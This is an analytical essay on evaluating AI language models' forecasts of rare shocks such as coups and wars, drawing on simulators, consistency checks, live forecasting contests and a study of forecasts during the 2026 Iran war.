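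When the researchers moved from single questions to groups in the strategy game, the average excess score on tail questions improved from 0.556 to 0.332 bits, but scores on the other questions got worse. On 231 questions with less extreme probabilities that appeared in both runs, the average forecast fell from 42 to 33 percent, while the true average was 49 percent. The two runs took place eleven days apart and differed in other ways too, but the pattern suggests that grouping lowers forecasts in general and that this is why it helps with rare events.

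A foreign ministry that asks a model about coup risk in one country at a time might therefore get much higher estimates than a tester who submits fifty countries together, and a score from one format may not apply to the other.

Two other choices could have affected the results. The researchers judged the tail forecasts by the log score, but the prompts for the city simulator named the Brier score, which gives a forecaster almost no reason to distinguish 1 percent from 5 percent. They have not tested whether naming a different rule changes the answers. They also requested the lowest reasoning setting each model allowed, or a small fixed reasoning budget. When they allowed seven models more reasoning on 200 questions from the strategy game, five improved, but all seven still did worse than always answering 50 percent. That check did not include tail questions, so models that reason at length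 may overestimate rare events less than these results suggest.

### What happens after one new fact

Simulations can also show how well a model revises a forecast, as an analyst must when deciding how much a mutiny raises the risk of a coup. For 400 cases in the strategy game, Lee and colleagues revealed one true fact about the next 30 turns, such as that two civilizations had gone to war, and asked the question again. They took the correct answer from the replays in which that fact was true.

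When the fact changed the true probability by more than 5 percentage points, models moved their forecasts in the right direction 86 to 94 percent of the time, but they were bad at judging how far to move them. Across all the cases, forecasts shifted by about 18 points on average and the true probabilities by about 7, and the revised forecasts were on average no more accurate than the originals. Asking again without revealing anything changed the forecasts by only 2.7 points, so the models were reacting to the fact and not just giving unstable answers.

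The third simulator models an epidemic and tests the kind of true counterfactual that FOCUS aimed to test. The researchers run the same outbreak with and without a vaccination campaign and ask for the number of new infections in each case. All 23 language models with complete answers did better than a simple forecast that ignored the campaign. The epidemic questions in the main results require estimates of quantities, not the probability of a rare event, so they provide no evidence about tail risks.

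### From a game to a government

A simulated city without a mayor has no generals and nobody who reads forecasts. In the first version of their benchmark, from June 2026, Lee and colleagues warned that the strategy game has fixed rules and rule-based opponents, so skill at forecasting it may not carry over to worlds with adaptive, human-like adversaries. Coup plotters are such adversaries, because they hide their plans and may call off an attempt when the government seems to expect it.

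The models have probably also read about these games in training, though not about the outcomes of these particular replays. Lee and colleagues gave the models 206 true or false statements about how Micropolis works. After allowing for general capability, models that scored higher on this test made better forecasts of events with moderate probabilities (a correlation of 0.59), but there was little sign of a link for tail events (0.12).

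Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, makes a more modest case for simulations. He accepts that the real world is harder to forecast than a game, but sees no obvious reason why the gaps in accuracy between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts should differ between the two. If he is right, a tester could use a game to learn how much accuracy a model loses when it moves from one type of question to another, even though its scores in the game would not carry over to the real world. The same reasoning could apply to the gap between ordinary and rare events, but nobody has shown that it does.

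Lee and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that their results are relevant to the real world. The first is that models made the same error in the strategy game and on historical records of US measles cases, which covered 1,339 seasons in individual states from 1928 to 1962. The researchers asked models for the value that an outcome had a 25 percent chance of exceeding. Outcomes exceeded it 55.8 percent of the time in the game, 150 turns ahead, and 82.3 percent of the time in the measles records, 20 weeks ahead.

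The match is weaker than it looks. The researchers chose measles seasons with large enough outbreaks and used data from the full season to pick forecast dates before the peak. A forecaster at the time could not have known that a large peak was coming, so even well-calibrated forecasts would have been too low in these cases. The comparison also measures predictions of the size of outcomes, which models underestimated. It does not test whether models overestimate the probability of rare events outside the games.

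The second kind of evidence is that models which do well in the simulations tend to do well in tests on real questions. Lee and colleagues combined nine scores from the three simulators and compared them with three leaderboards:

| Leaderboard | Models in common | Rank correlation | After allowing for general capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus FutureEval | 18 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| Prophet Arena | 9 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
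| ForecastBench | 17 | 0.37 | −0.25 |

The correlation is weak for ForecastBench, the group's own benchmark of real questions. Its 95 percent interval runs from −0.22 to 0.81, which is consistent with either no relationship or a strong one. Part of the difficulty is that six of the eight most capable models have no ForecastBench score. But the gap remains on the 14 models that both FutureEval and ForecastBench cover, where the correlations were 0.85 for FutureEval and 0.46 for ForecastBench.

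The last column matters more because better models do better at most things, so two tests can agree without measuring anything specific to forecasting. Once the researchers adjusted for general capability, all three intervals included zero. There is even less evidence for rare shocks, because only two of the nine scores come from tail questions and the leaderboards consist mostly of ordinary questions. On their own, the tail scores correlated with ForecastBench at 0.45 for the city simulator and 0.12 for the strategy game, and neither correlation was statistically significant.

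### Checking whether forecasts fit together

A consistency check needs neither a simulator nor a known outcome. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) start with an ordinary forecasting question and have a language model write related ones, such as its negation or a version that depends on another event. A model then checks the sets of questions and rejects any that aren't logically related as intended. The researchers put each remaining question to the forecaster separately and measure how far its answers depart from the rules of probability.

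The simplest rule is that the probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 100 percent. Suppose a model gives a coup in country X a 2 percent chance and gives "no coup" 95 percent. If the model sold bets at those prices, a gambler could pay 2 cents for a ticket worth $1 after a coup and 95 cents for a ticket worth $1 otherwise. The gambler would collect $1 for 97 cents whatever happened. Paleka and colleagues turn this idea into a score, the largest profit a trader could guarantee in a market whose prices follow a logarithmic rule. If *p* is the forecast for the coup and *r* the forecast for no coup, the score is

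Violation = −2 · log(√(*p*(1 − *r*)) + √((1 − *p*)*r*))

The violation is zero when *p* and *r* add up to 1. A check counts as failed when the violation reaches 0.01, which is about what forecasts of 50 and 60 percent would produce.

That threshold is too lenient for tail questions. The forecasts of 2 and 95 percent give a violation of 0.007 and pass, although the second implies a coup risk of 5 percent, two and a half times the first. A threshold of 0.001 would catch even a difference between 2 and 3 percent. But it would also fail a model whose answers near 50 percent vary by just over three points, so a tester might use a stricter threshold only for rare events.

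Other rules connect a shock to its precursors. The table gives three models' answers about a mutiny and a successful coup in the same country within twelve months:

| Question | Inconsistent model | Consistent model | Consistent alarmist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be a mutiny? | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| If there is a mutiny, will there be a coup? | 15% | 15% | 30% |
| If there is no mutiny, will there be a coup? | 1% | 0.56% | 10% |
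| Will there be both a mutiny and a coup? | 3% | 1.5% | 15% |
| Will there be a coup? | 2% | 2% | 20% |

The inconsistent model breaks three rules. It considers a mutiny and a coup together more likely than a coup of any kind, which is impossible. Multiplying its first two answers gives 1.5 percent for both events, not 3 percent. And its overall risk should be the average of the two conditional risks, weighted by the chance of a mutiny:

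0.10 × 0.15 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.024

That is 2.4 percent, not 2 percent. A tester can find all this without waiting to see whether a coup takes place. The method also suits questions that will stay open for years. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 checks from 900 questions that resolve by 2028.

### Consistent but wrong

The alarmist in the last column passes every check because its answers are consistent with one another, but if the true risk is 2 percent, its forecast is ten times too high. Many different sets of forecasts satisfy the rules of probability, which only constrain how forecasts relate to one another. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50 percent to everything passes several of their checks. A model that has memorized the coup from its training data could also pass, by answering 100 percent for the coup and zero for its absence.

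Inconsistency is still useful evidence, because contradictory forecasts can't all be right. Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. They tested forecasters built on eight models from 2024, using 242 questions from forecasting sites and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. The rule for conditional probabilities requires the first two answers in the table to multiply to the fourth. Violations of this rule had a correlation with Brier scores of 0.92 on the questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on the model-written ones.

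Other rules were much less informative. For negation, the correlation was 0.60 on the questions from forecasting sites but −0.36 on those from the news, where less consistent forecasters were slightly more accurate. General ability explains part of the pattern, since error rates on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, also correlated with the Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The researchers caution that they tested too few forecasters to be sure the pattern will hold for later models. It may not hold for coups either, since the questions were ordinary ones.

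Their attempt to improve forecasts shows more directly that consistency does not guarantee accuracy. They built a system that adjusts a model's answers to related questions until the answers agree with one another. It became more consistent on the rules it was adjusting for, but it did not reliably become more accurate or more consistent on other rules. If developers trained models to pass such checks, passing would become weaker evidence of good judgment.

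Another check is especially useful for rare shocks because it tests the overall level of a model's forecasts. The probabilities a model gives to a successful coup in each country must add up to the expected number of successful coups worldwide. An average of 10 percent across 200 countries implies 20 successful coups a year, while the historical rate implies about four. The check tests only the average, so a model that gives every country 2 percent will pass.

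## What live forecasting contests show

Unlike simulated cities and consistency checks, live contests require waiting for real outcomes, but no model can have read the answers. By late 2026 the best AI systems were close to the best human forecasters in the main live contests. Whether that is evidence of good judgment on coups or defaults depends on how many rare events each contest contains and how much of each forecast the model had to work out for itself.

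### How ForecastBench scores people and models

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which issues 500 questions per round. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates using conflict counts, economic series, share prices and Wikipedia statistics. The other half are market questions, which the institute takes from Polymarket, Manifold, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative.

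In August 2026 Dominus examined the benchmark's code and 423,396 resolved market forecasts. The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who forecast once, on July 21, 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions and 521 of their dataset questions had resolved. The overall score is the plain average of the two category scores, so each of these market questions counts about nine times as much as each dataset question.

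Current models answer newer questions than the superforecasters did, so raw Brier scores would partly measure whose questions were easier. For market questions, the institute therefore subtracts the market's own error:

Adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts were due

On their 57 questions, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 and the market had 0.1003, which gives an adjusted score of −0.0173. A negative number means that the forecaster beat the market. The published index then converts this to a scale on which higher is better:

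Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + *C*))

*C* is the average Brier score of the market price across all resolved market questions. It was 0.0769 in August 2026, which gave the superforecasters an index of 75.6. Their index had been 80.3 in April. It fell because *C* changes as questions resolve; their forecasts were two years old and their adjusted score was the same. Index scores published on two dates may therefore show a decline even when the forecasts have not become less accurate.

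### The claim of parity

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* listed several systems whose overall accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from the superforecasters'. The best one, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and filters it. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final probability.

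The institute calculated the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if a system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. This p-value was 0.41 for Cassi, 0.15 and 0.16 for submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

On market questions alone, Cassi's system became the first AI to rank above the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute considers this significant because market questions often call for judgment about one-off events, while looking up numbers and calculating base rates helps on dataset questions. But the lead is small. By Dominus's figures, Cassi beat the market by 0.0220 and the superforecasters beat it by 0.0173. If the two results are independent, the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from about 0.020 in the superforecasters' favor to 0.029 in Cassi's.

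Seventeen submissions also ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions. Systems typically appear there about ten days after submission, when only their seven-day forecasts can have resolved. Early positions can be unstable. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (April 2026), four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters in March, and only one still did a month later. The dataset results add little evidence about forecasting shocks, because the closest question template covers tenfold increases in violence, and answering zero every time is nearly optimal for those questions.

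### The objections and the institute's answers

Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. Its main objection, in *Not So Fast* (July 2026), is that the institute compares steadily improving AI systems with a single set of human forecasts from 2024. Those superforecasters also worked largely alone and had little chance to update their forecasts. The company cites experiments from the original forecasting tournaments in which teams consistently beat individuals. In its April critique, it adds that participants faced many questions under severe time pressure. By its account, questions drew about eight superforecasters on average, while a basic commercial project uses at least 16.

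These are good reasons to interpret the result narrowly. The AI systems matched the median of a small group working quickly and separately, and a well-run team might do better. But these reasons don't show how much better, and they don't suggest that the systems' own scores are wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute had already acknowledged much of this. In its July report, it said that it last collected superforecasts in 2024, that the statistical extrapolation grows less reliable over time, and that overlapping intervals fit parity better than AI superiority. It planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. Good Judgment answers that the results of another round with the same design would also become outdated.

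To compare humans and AI systems that answered different questions, the institute adjusts scores for question difficulty. Dominus reports that the institute tested several scoring methods on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. Rankings by the adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the true order, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Brier scores. Dominus also checked whether the superforecasters had received an unusually favorable mix of questions. Reweighting for how certain the market was changed their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179. Neither check accounts for changes in the markets' accuracy. If prices became more accurate between 2024 and 2026, beating them by the same amount would now take more skill, and the comparison would underrate the AI systems.

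Good Judgment also argues that market questions do not always test judgment. It cites two of the institute's own examples, whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Forecasters can use sports records for the first and climate records for the second. They have much less data for predicting a coup in a country with no recent coups, and the company says its clients mostly bring it problems like this.

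### Measuring what a model adds to the price

A model can do well on market questions by repeating the price in its prompt, as GPT-4.5 often did. The adjusted score corrects for this by measuring accuracy relative to the market's, so a forecaster who copies the due-date price gets exactly zero, however accurate that price is.

The price in the prompt is ten days older, and Dominus found that its Brier score was 0.0076 worse. Adding 0.0076 to *C* in the index formula gives a score of 70.9 for repeating the supplied price, which is Dominus's copier line. In August 2026 the superforecasters were 4.7 points above this line and Cassi was 5.7 points above it. Three quarters of the 273 leaderboard entries were on or below the line.

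ForecastBench also runs its own basic models on the same market questions with and without the market price. Their median score was 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it, and always answering 50 percent scores 50. So nearly all of these models' apparent skill on these questions came from the price, and their forecasts were less accurate on average than the price itself.

Dominus then tested 527 forecasters against the market, correcting for the number of tests to limit the expected share of false findings to 5 percent. Of these forecasters, 442 were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

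Finding no winner does not prove that no forecaster has an edge. Dominus describes the benchmark as the price that forecasters were shown, but the adjusted score uses the newer price from the due date. A model that copied the older price would therefore look worse than the market if it answered enough questions. The correction was also very demanding. To be the only one of 527 forecasters to pass, a forecaster would need a p-value below about 0.0001, but Dominus's method, which redrew the questions 2,000 times, could not produce one below 0.0005.

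Without the correction, two forecasters clearly beat the market:

| | Adjusted score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecasters | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

Dominus considers it fair to test the superforecasters and Cassi separately because other people had named them beforehand. This argument is good for the superforecasters, whom the institute chose as the human baseline before anyone knew the outcomes. It is weaker for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it topped the same leaderboard. Its score may still include the luck that helps put any system first.

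The institute told Dominus that it uses the due-date price because systems in the main tournament can search the web and could look up the latest price themselves. The choice is sensible, because a system that replaced the old price with the current one would gain 0.0076 without using any judgment. Dominus also stresses that a forecast's being close to the market price doesn't prove it was copied, and that the human forecasters saw the prices too. One superforecaster wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right."

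Good Judgment argues that dependence on markets is a weakness in a crisis. It describes a Financial Times backtest on US interest-rate decisions starting in November 2024, in which an AI system did about as well as the market. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers." Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters put the chance of a cut at 100 percent, while the market was in the low 90s. The US central bank did cut rates, but it decides on them only eight times a year, so the test can have covered only about fourteen decisions.

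The company's other example, the 2023 collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, is closer to a shock. Futures markets swung sharply toward predicting that the central bank would stop raising rates. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right again. A system that followed the market would have made the same mistake. But Good Judgment chose this episode after the fact, and one such success can't show that superforecasters predict better than markets in a crisis.

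Comparing a model's forecasts with market prices still leaves few shocks to test it on. Suppose a market consistently puts coup risk at 2 percent when the true risk is 5 percent, and a model correctly forecasts 5 percent. Its expected advantage is only 0.0009 per question, so a tester would need about 1,660 independent questions to detect it with the usual 80 percent power.

### FutureEval's shrinking gap

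In its FutureEval tournaments, Metaculus compares AI forecasting systems, or bots, with its Pro Forecasters, people it selects for their records on the site. It designed the tournaments to prevent bots from copying forecasts. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring tournament, in which 173 bots answered 297 scored questions. Ten Pros answered 99 of those questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots.

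To form a bot team, Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on questions the Pros did not answer. Luck on the shared questions therefore couldn't help a bot qualify. The team's forecast on a yes-or-no question is the median of its members' forecasts, and the same goes for the Pros. If an event happens, the bot team's score is

100 × log(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability)

with natural logarithms. If it doesn't happen, the formula uses the two teams' probabilities of "no". A score of −20 means that the bots gave the actual outcome about 18 percent less probability than the Pros did, such as 41 percent instead of 50.

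| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.9 to 2.4 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.5 to 6 |

The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which gives a p-value of 0.935. The interval here is calculated from that p-value, which places the score 0.08 standard errors below zero and so implies a standard error of about 3.2 points.

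The improvement between Q2 2025 and spring 2026 is far too large to be due to chance. It also makes one point in Good Judgment's July critique out of date, since the critique cited Metaculus's earlier reports that the Pros led every contest by a wide margin. The change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

The human Pros still led the individual rankings. In summer they took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Adding more bots to the team did not help. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far below the team of ten.

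### Why a p-value of 0.935 does not prove equality

A high p-value means the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with sizable differences. The summer interval includes a true lead of six points for either side, which corresponds to giving the actual outcome about 6 percent more probability.

To argue that two teams are equal, a tester has to decide beforehand how small a gap would be negligible and then show that the true gap is probably smaller. If the limit is five points, the standard test at the 5 percent level requires the whole 90 percent interval for the gap to lie within five points of zero. The spring interval, from about −4.3 to 1.8, meets that requirement, but the summer interval, from about −5.6 to 5.0, does not. The spring tournament is therefore better evidence that the teams were close, even though its measured gap was five times as large.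 If the true gap was the same in both seasons, weighting the two results by their precision gives a combined estimate of −1.0 points, with a 95 percent interval from about −4.1 to 2.1.

This equality may not extend to rare events. Suppose that five of 99 questions each have a true probability of 3 percent, and that the Pros answer 3 percent while the bots answer 1 percent. Relative to the Pros, the bots lose about 110 points on each of these events that happens and gain 2 points on each one that doesn't. The Pros' average advantage is 1.3 points per question on these five, but only 0.07 points per question over the whole tournament, which is far too small to notice. In 86 percent of seasons, none of the five events happens, and the bots outscore the Pros on these questions even though their forecasts are a third of the true probability.

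The spring tournament covered a wide range of topics, including geopolitics and nuclear risks, but typical questions were how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. A third of the yes-or-no questions resolved yes, so most can't have been about rare events. In Wilson's breakdown by question format, the bots scored −2.5 on yes-or-no questions, −5.0 on multiple-choice questions and 3.5 on numerical ones, but these groups are small.

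Contest rules and tactics can also hide poor judgment about extremes. Metaculus's software rejects a numerical forecast that puts almost no probability inside the permitted range, so bots aren't penalized for their worst numerical answers. More than a third of the winning bots in the fall 2025 tournament had a fixed minimum and maximum for their forecasts, since one confident mistake can erase a season's gains. A bot with a minimum of 3 percent may do well in the contest, but a foreign ministry couldn't use its forecasts to distinguish a 3 percent coup risk from a 0.3 percent one.

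### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open contest in which people and AI systems compete against each other. AI systems took the top two places in the summer 2026 Cup, and Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026) reported that no AI had won it before.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) reports that the contest has about fifty questions a season, such as who would win an election in Nepal. With so few questions, a season may include no shocks.

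Luck also affects the top rankings in a short contest. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places on August 20. If those ten entrants had been equally skilled and their luck independent, AI systems would still have taken both first and second place in 22 percent of contests. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches and doesn't think they prove that AI systems equal the best humans.

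He does think that the systems are now close, though a year earlier he argued that they were not. His explanation is that human forecasters often use judgment in place of analysis that would take too long, and an AI system can do that analysis. Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. If he is right, AI systems should be good at assembling base rates for coups from scattered records. He also reports that they are sometimes too confident and miss connections that other forecasters would make. Those flaws may matter more than research speed when a shock has no close precedents, but the Cup has too few such questions to show whether they do.

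### Prophet Arena

Prophet Arena takes its questions from the prediction market Kalshi. It gives every model the same news summaries and market prices, which removes differences in searching and tests how models use the information. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), Yang, Mahns and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,367 events that resolved before October 11, 2025. The models are now old, but the design shows what comparing forecasts with prices can teach.

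| | Brier score | Average return on $1 bets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.184 ± 0.006 | $0.943 ± 0.042 |
| Market price | 0.187 ± 0.006 | $0.899 ± 0.043 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.194 ± 0.006 | $0.909 ± 0.101 |

The researchers calculated the return by betting $1 on each market, on whichever side was better value according to the model's forecast. GPT-5 was about as accurate as the market, but its bets lost almost 6 cents per dollar. A model that only copies the market price gains nothing under this rule, so the return is another way to measure what a model adds beyond that price.

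For rare events, the return on bets is a very noisy measure of a model's judgment. If a coup contract costs 2 cents and pays $1, a $1 bet returns $50 after a coup and nothing otherwise. If a model correctly puts the risk at 3 percent, its bets would earn an average profit of 50 cents per dollar before fees. That is an enormous edge, but a tester would need about 2,300 independent bets to detect it reliably.

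In Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues found that several leading models had better Brier scores than the market when they forecast far ahead. Close to the outcome, the market was better because traders reacted faster to news. This pattern is encouraging, since a government would want long-range forecasts of coups. But 76 percent of the events concerned sports, and only 7 percent, fewer than 100 events, concerned politics. The researchers say that their results held up when they weighted the categories more equally, but that doesn't show whether the pattern holds for political shocks.

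The test also contains many unlikely outcomes, since the 1,367 events comprise 72,136 separate yes-or-no markets. OpenAI's o3, the best-calibrated model, was almost always right when it gave a probability below 10 percent or above 90 percent. Much of this accuracy may be easier to achieve than it looks, because in a market on which team will win a championship, most teams must lose, and a forecaster can give the weak ones low probabilities with little risk. The number of countries that will have a coup is not fixed in this way. The 0-to-10 percent range is also too broad to show whether a model can distinguish a 1 percent chance from a 5 percent chance.

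### What the overall scores imply about rare events

Dominus groups ForecastBench questions by market price, which is the closest these contests come to a breakdown by base rate. About half the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100 percent. Compared with the market, the average forecaster did worst on these near-certain questions and best where the market was least certain, a difference of 0.035 in Brier score. The difference was 0.013 among the 90 strongest forecasters, so weak systems account for much of it.

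This is only an indirect warning about low probabilities, because the group mixes events that the market considered very unlikely with events it considered nearly sure. It also mixes long-standing small risks with questions that were almost settled, such as a contest with one clear leader. The superforecasters had a smaller share of near-certain questions than the full pool, so fewer than 29 of their 57. At an average risk of 2 percent, those questions would probably include no surprises, so ForecastBench can't show how well its human baseline judges rare events either.

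A good overall average can rule out gross errors, but not smaller errors on rare events. Suppose half of all market questions have a true probability of 2 percent. A system that answers 30 percent to each would add 0.039 to its average Brier score, enough to keep it off the top of the leaderboard. If it answers 10 percent, as many models did for rare disasters in simulated cities, it adds 0.0032. If such questions make up a twentieth of the total, the added loss falls to 0.0003, about a fiftieth of the margin of error on Cassi's score. A system could therefore overstate every coup risk fivefold and still match superforecasters overall.

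Including the market price in the prompt weakens even the first conclusion. A leading system on ForecastBench must give low probabilities where the market does, but it can do that by staying close to the price it was given. FutureEval avoids giving the bots the Pros' forecasts, so low probabilities there are better evidence of the bots' own judgment. However, its 99 shared questions are too few to check whether those probabilities are accurate.

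New kinds of questions could make live contests more informative about shocks. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions to ForecastBench in fall 2026, in which a model gives the values that an outcome has a stated chance of exceeding. Unlike the current up-or-down questions, these would show how much probability a model gives to a very large fall in a price. Preseen already publishes a forecast on whether the Nasdaq will fall at least 65 percent from its peak before the end of 2030. This forecast is recorded in advance, but it will yield only one outcome, which could take up to four years.

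Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, has begun to record AI forecasts alongside human ones. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives probabilities and written reasoning from three AI forecasting companies, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, along with forecasts from the Metaculus community and, for six events, from experts. Six outcomes are too few to rank the forecasters, but because the reasoning was recorded before the events, readers can later check whether a forecaster who gave a low probability had considered the course that events actually took.

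## What tests on real wars and economic shocks show

Live contests cover so many subjects that even a major war affects only a few of their questions. Some researchers have instead followed one war as it unfolded, or compared language models with statistical forecasts on large sets of conflict and economic questions.

### Forecasting a war as it spread

On February 28, 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran. The war soon directly affected at least a dozen countries, according to the conflict tracker CrisisWatch (2026). *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested five models on the war's early days: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and two Chinese open models, Kimi-K2.5 and Qwen3.5-35B.

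The researchers chose 11 moments between February 27 and March 6, including the first strikes, Qatar's halt to gas production and the naming of a new supreme leader in Iran. For each moment they wrote three to five checkable questions, 42 in all. The prompt contained news from 12 outlets, starting on February 1 and ending at that moment. There were 158 articles before the first moment and 1,787 before the last, by which point the oldest no longer fit in the prompt. Each model answered each question once, with an analysis and a probability. At every moment the models also answered five open questions, such as how the conflict would end, but the researchers did not score those answers.

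A question counted as yes if the event had happened by the time the paper was written. The paper is dated March 18, and every question had at least a week to resolve. But the prompts gave no deadline, so a model might have been estimating the chance of an event within a week or within a year.

The score is 1 minus the average absolute error, so higher is better and always answering 50 percent scores 0.50.

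| Theme | Questions | Average score | Lowest and highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outbreak of the war | 13 | 0.74 | 0.62 and 0.78 |
| Spread to new countries and targets | 13 | 0.67 | 0.63 and 0.74 |
| Economic effects | 9 | 0.79 | 0.69 and 0.88 |
| Political signals and leadership | 7 | 0.67 | 0.55 and 0.78 |
| All questions | 42 | 0.72 | 0.63 and 0.75 |

Li, Li and Zhou conclude that the models were more reliable on economic consequences than on ambiguous political intentions. But the economic questions may have been easier. One was whether attacks on tankers and a refinery could make oil prices volatile, and another was whether gas prices would rise after Qatar stopped production.

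Absolute error is also not a proper scoring rule. It rewards exaggerated forecasts, so GPT-5.4's overall score of 0.63, the lowest, may partly reflect cautious answers. For this reason, the researchers warn against ranking the models.

Two questions concerned very rare events. The first asked whether nuclear weapons could be used in the conflict. The models' scores imply forecasts of 3 to 15 percent, and the lowest forecast scored best because no nuclear weapon was used by the cutoff. The second asked whether Iran would withdraw from its nuclear non-proliferation commitments. The scores imply an average forecast of 82 percent, but Iran had not withdrawn by the cutoff. That looks like a large overestimate, though the missing deadline makes it hard to judge. Claude's score implies a forecast of 66 percent, but it wrote that a formal withdrawal was unlikely in the near term, so its forecast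 may have included lesser steps.

### How the models read the signs before the strikes

On February 27, the day before the attack, the models' scores implied a 75 to 90 percent chance of direct US strikes on Iran. Their main argument was that the US had assembled so large a force that it would lose credibility if it withdrew without major concessions.

The models' other answers fit poorly with this. GPT-5.4 put the chance of strikes at 75 percent, but it also put the chance that the US would prioritize sanctions or diplomacy over military action at 60 percent. The US could have tried one and then the other, so the two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other. But when the researchers asked how the crisis would most likely end, all five models expected a fairly quick settlement and treated the buildup mainly as pressure in negotiations.

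The danger was also public knowledge by then. ACAPS's *Anticipating Possible US Strikes on Iran* (2026), an analysis for humanitarian organizations, had appeared on February 10. Before the strikes, ACLED's analysts called the risk of war "exceptionally high." In one answer, Qwen cited a February 18 report in which a source put the chance of military action at 90 percent. That report came out before the first test, so a model could have made a high forecast by following it.

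The timing was harder to foresee. On February 23, Polymarket traders put the chance of a US strike by February 27 at 13 percent, according to bne IntelliNews' *Polymarket traders put chance of US strike on Iran in 24 hours* (2026). The strikes began a day after that deadline. The models' forecasts of 75 to 90 percent had no deadline, so they don't show that the models forecast better than the traders.

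### The reasoning during the war

Li, Li and Zhou read all the answers and found that the models often considered incentives and practical limits, not just official statements. When Iranian officials threatened unlimited retaliation, the models mostly predicted attacks on military targets. Asked whether NATO would join the war, they pointed out that it acts by consensus and that nobody had attacked a member. Claude wrote that insurers could in effect close the Strait of Hormuz by canceling ships' policies, even if Iran did not physically block it.

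The models' forecasts also changed with the news. They first predicted a quick settlement, but later predicted that economic pain and munitions shortages would force a pause within weeks, with a lasting settlement much further away. None predicted a traditional world war. By March 6, several models' forecasts included the possibility that Iran's local commanders might keep fighting even if someone in Tehran agreed to a ceasefire.

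An analyst could use these considerations, but a sensible argument does not guarantee a sensible probability. The researchers report that when the models considered whether Britain would become directly involved, Gemini gave weight to opposition politicians calling for war, while Claude and GPT-5.4 noted that Britain had stayed out of the first strikes. The scores imply a probability of 65 percent for Gemini and 18 percent for Claude. GPT-5.4's implied probability was 55 percent, much closer to Gemini's even though its argument resembled Claude's.

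### Later news in the prompts

The war began after the models were trained, so they could not have learned its course from training, but the articles in their prompts may have revealed later events. One question, set at the moment of the first Israeli and US strikes, was whether Iran would retaliate. Claude gave a 95 percent probability and wrote that Iran had already fired missiles at US bases in five countries. It also named Mojtaba Khamenei as the new supreme leader, although the researchers date his succession to March 3, three days after the strikes began.

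The likely cause is that editors updated some articles after publication, as in the backtests that used date-filtered web searches. The researchers selected articles by publication time but took the full text from the outlets' websites. All five models received the same articles, so all could have read the later news. The other four published answers to this question show no sign of that news, and several treat the strikes as still only a possibility. Leaked text may therefore have affected some answers much more than others. The quoted answers from February 27 contain no obvious leak, but a full audit would require checking the articles themselves.

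### What one war cannot show

To help choose the 11 moments, Li, Li and Zhou interviewed five people in the Middle East about the events they remembered most vividly. This was a reasonable way to find turning points, but it selects moments by how important they proved to be. The test contains no quiet weeks and no military buildup that ended without a war.

Suppose the US assembled a similar force ten times and attacked three times. A model that forecast an 81 percent chance of attack each time, the average forecast here, would have a Brier score of 0.47, far worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50 percent. If it were tested only on one of those attacks, the same model would look excellent. Because all 42 questions concern one war, they provide much less evidence than 42 unrelated ones.

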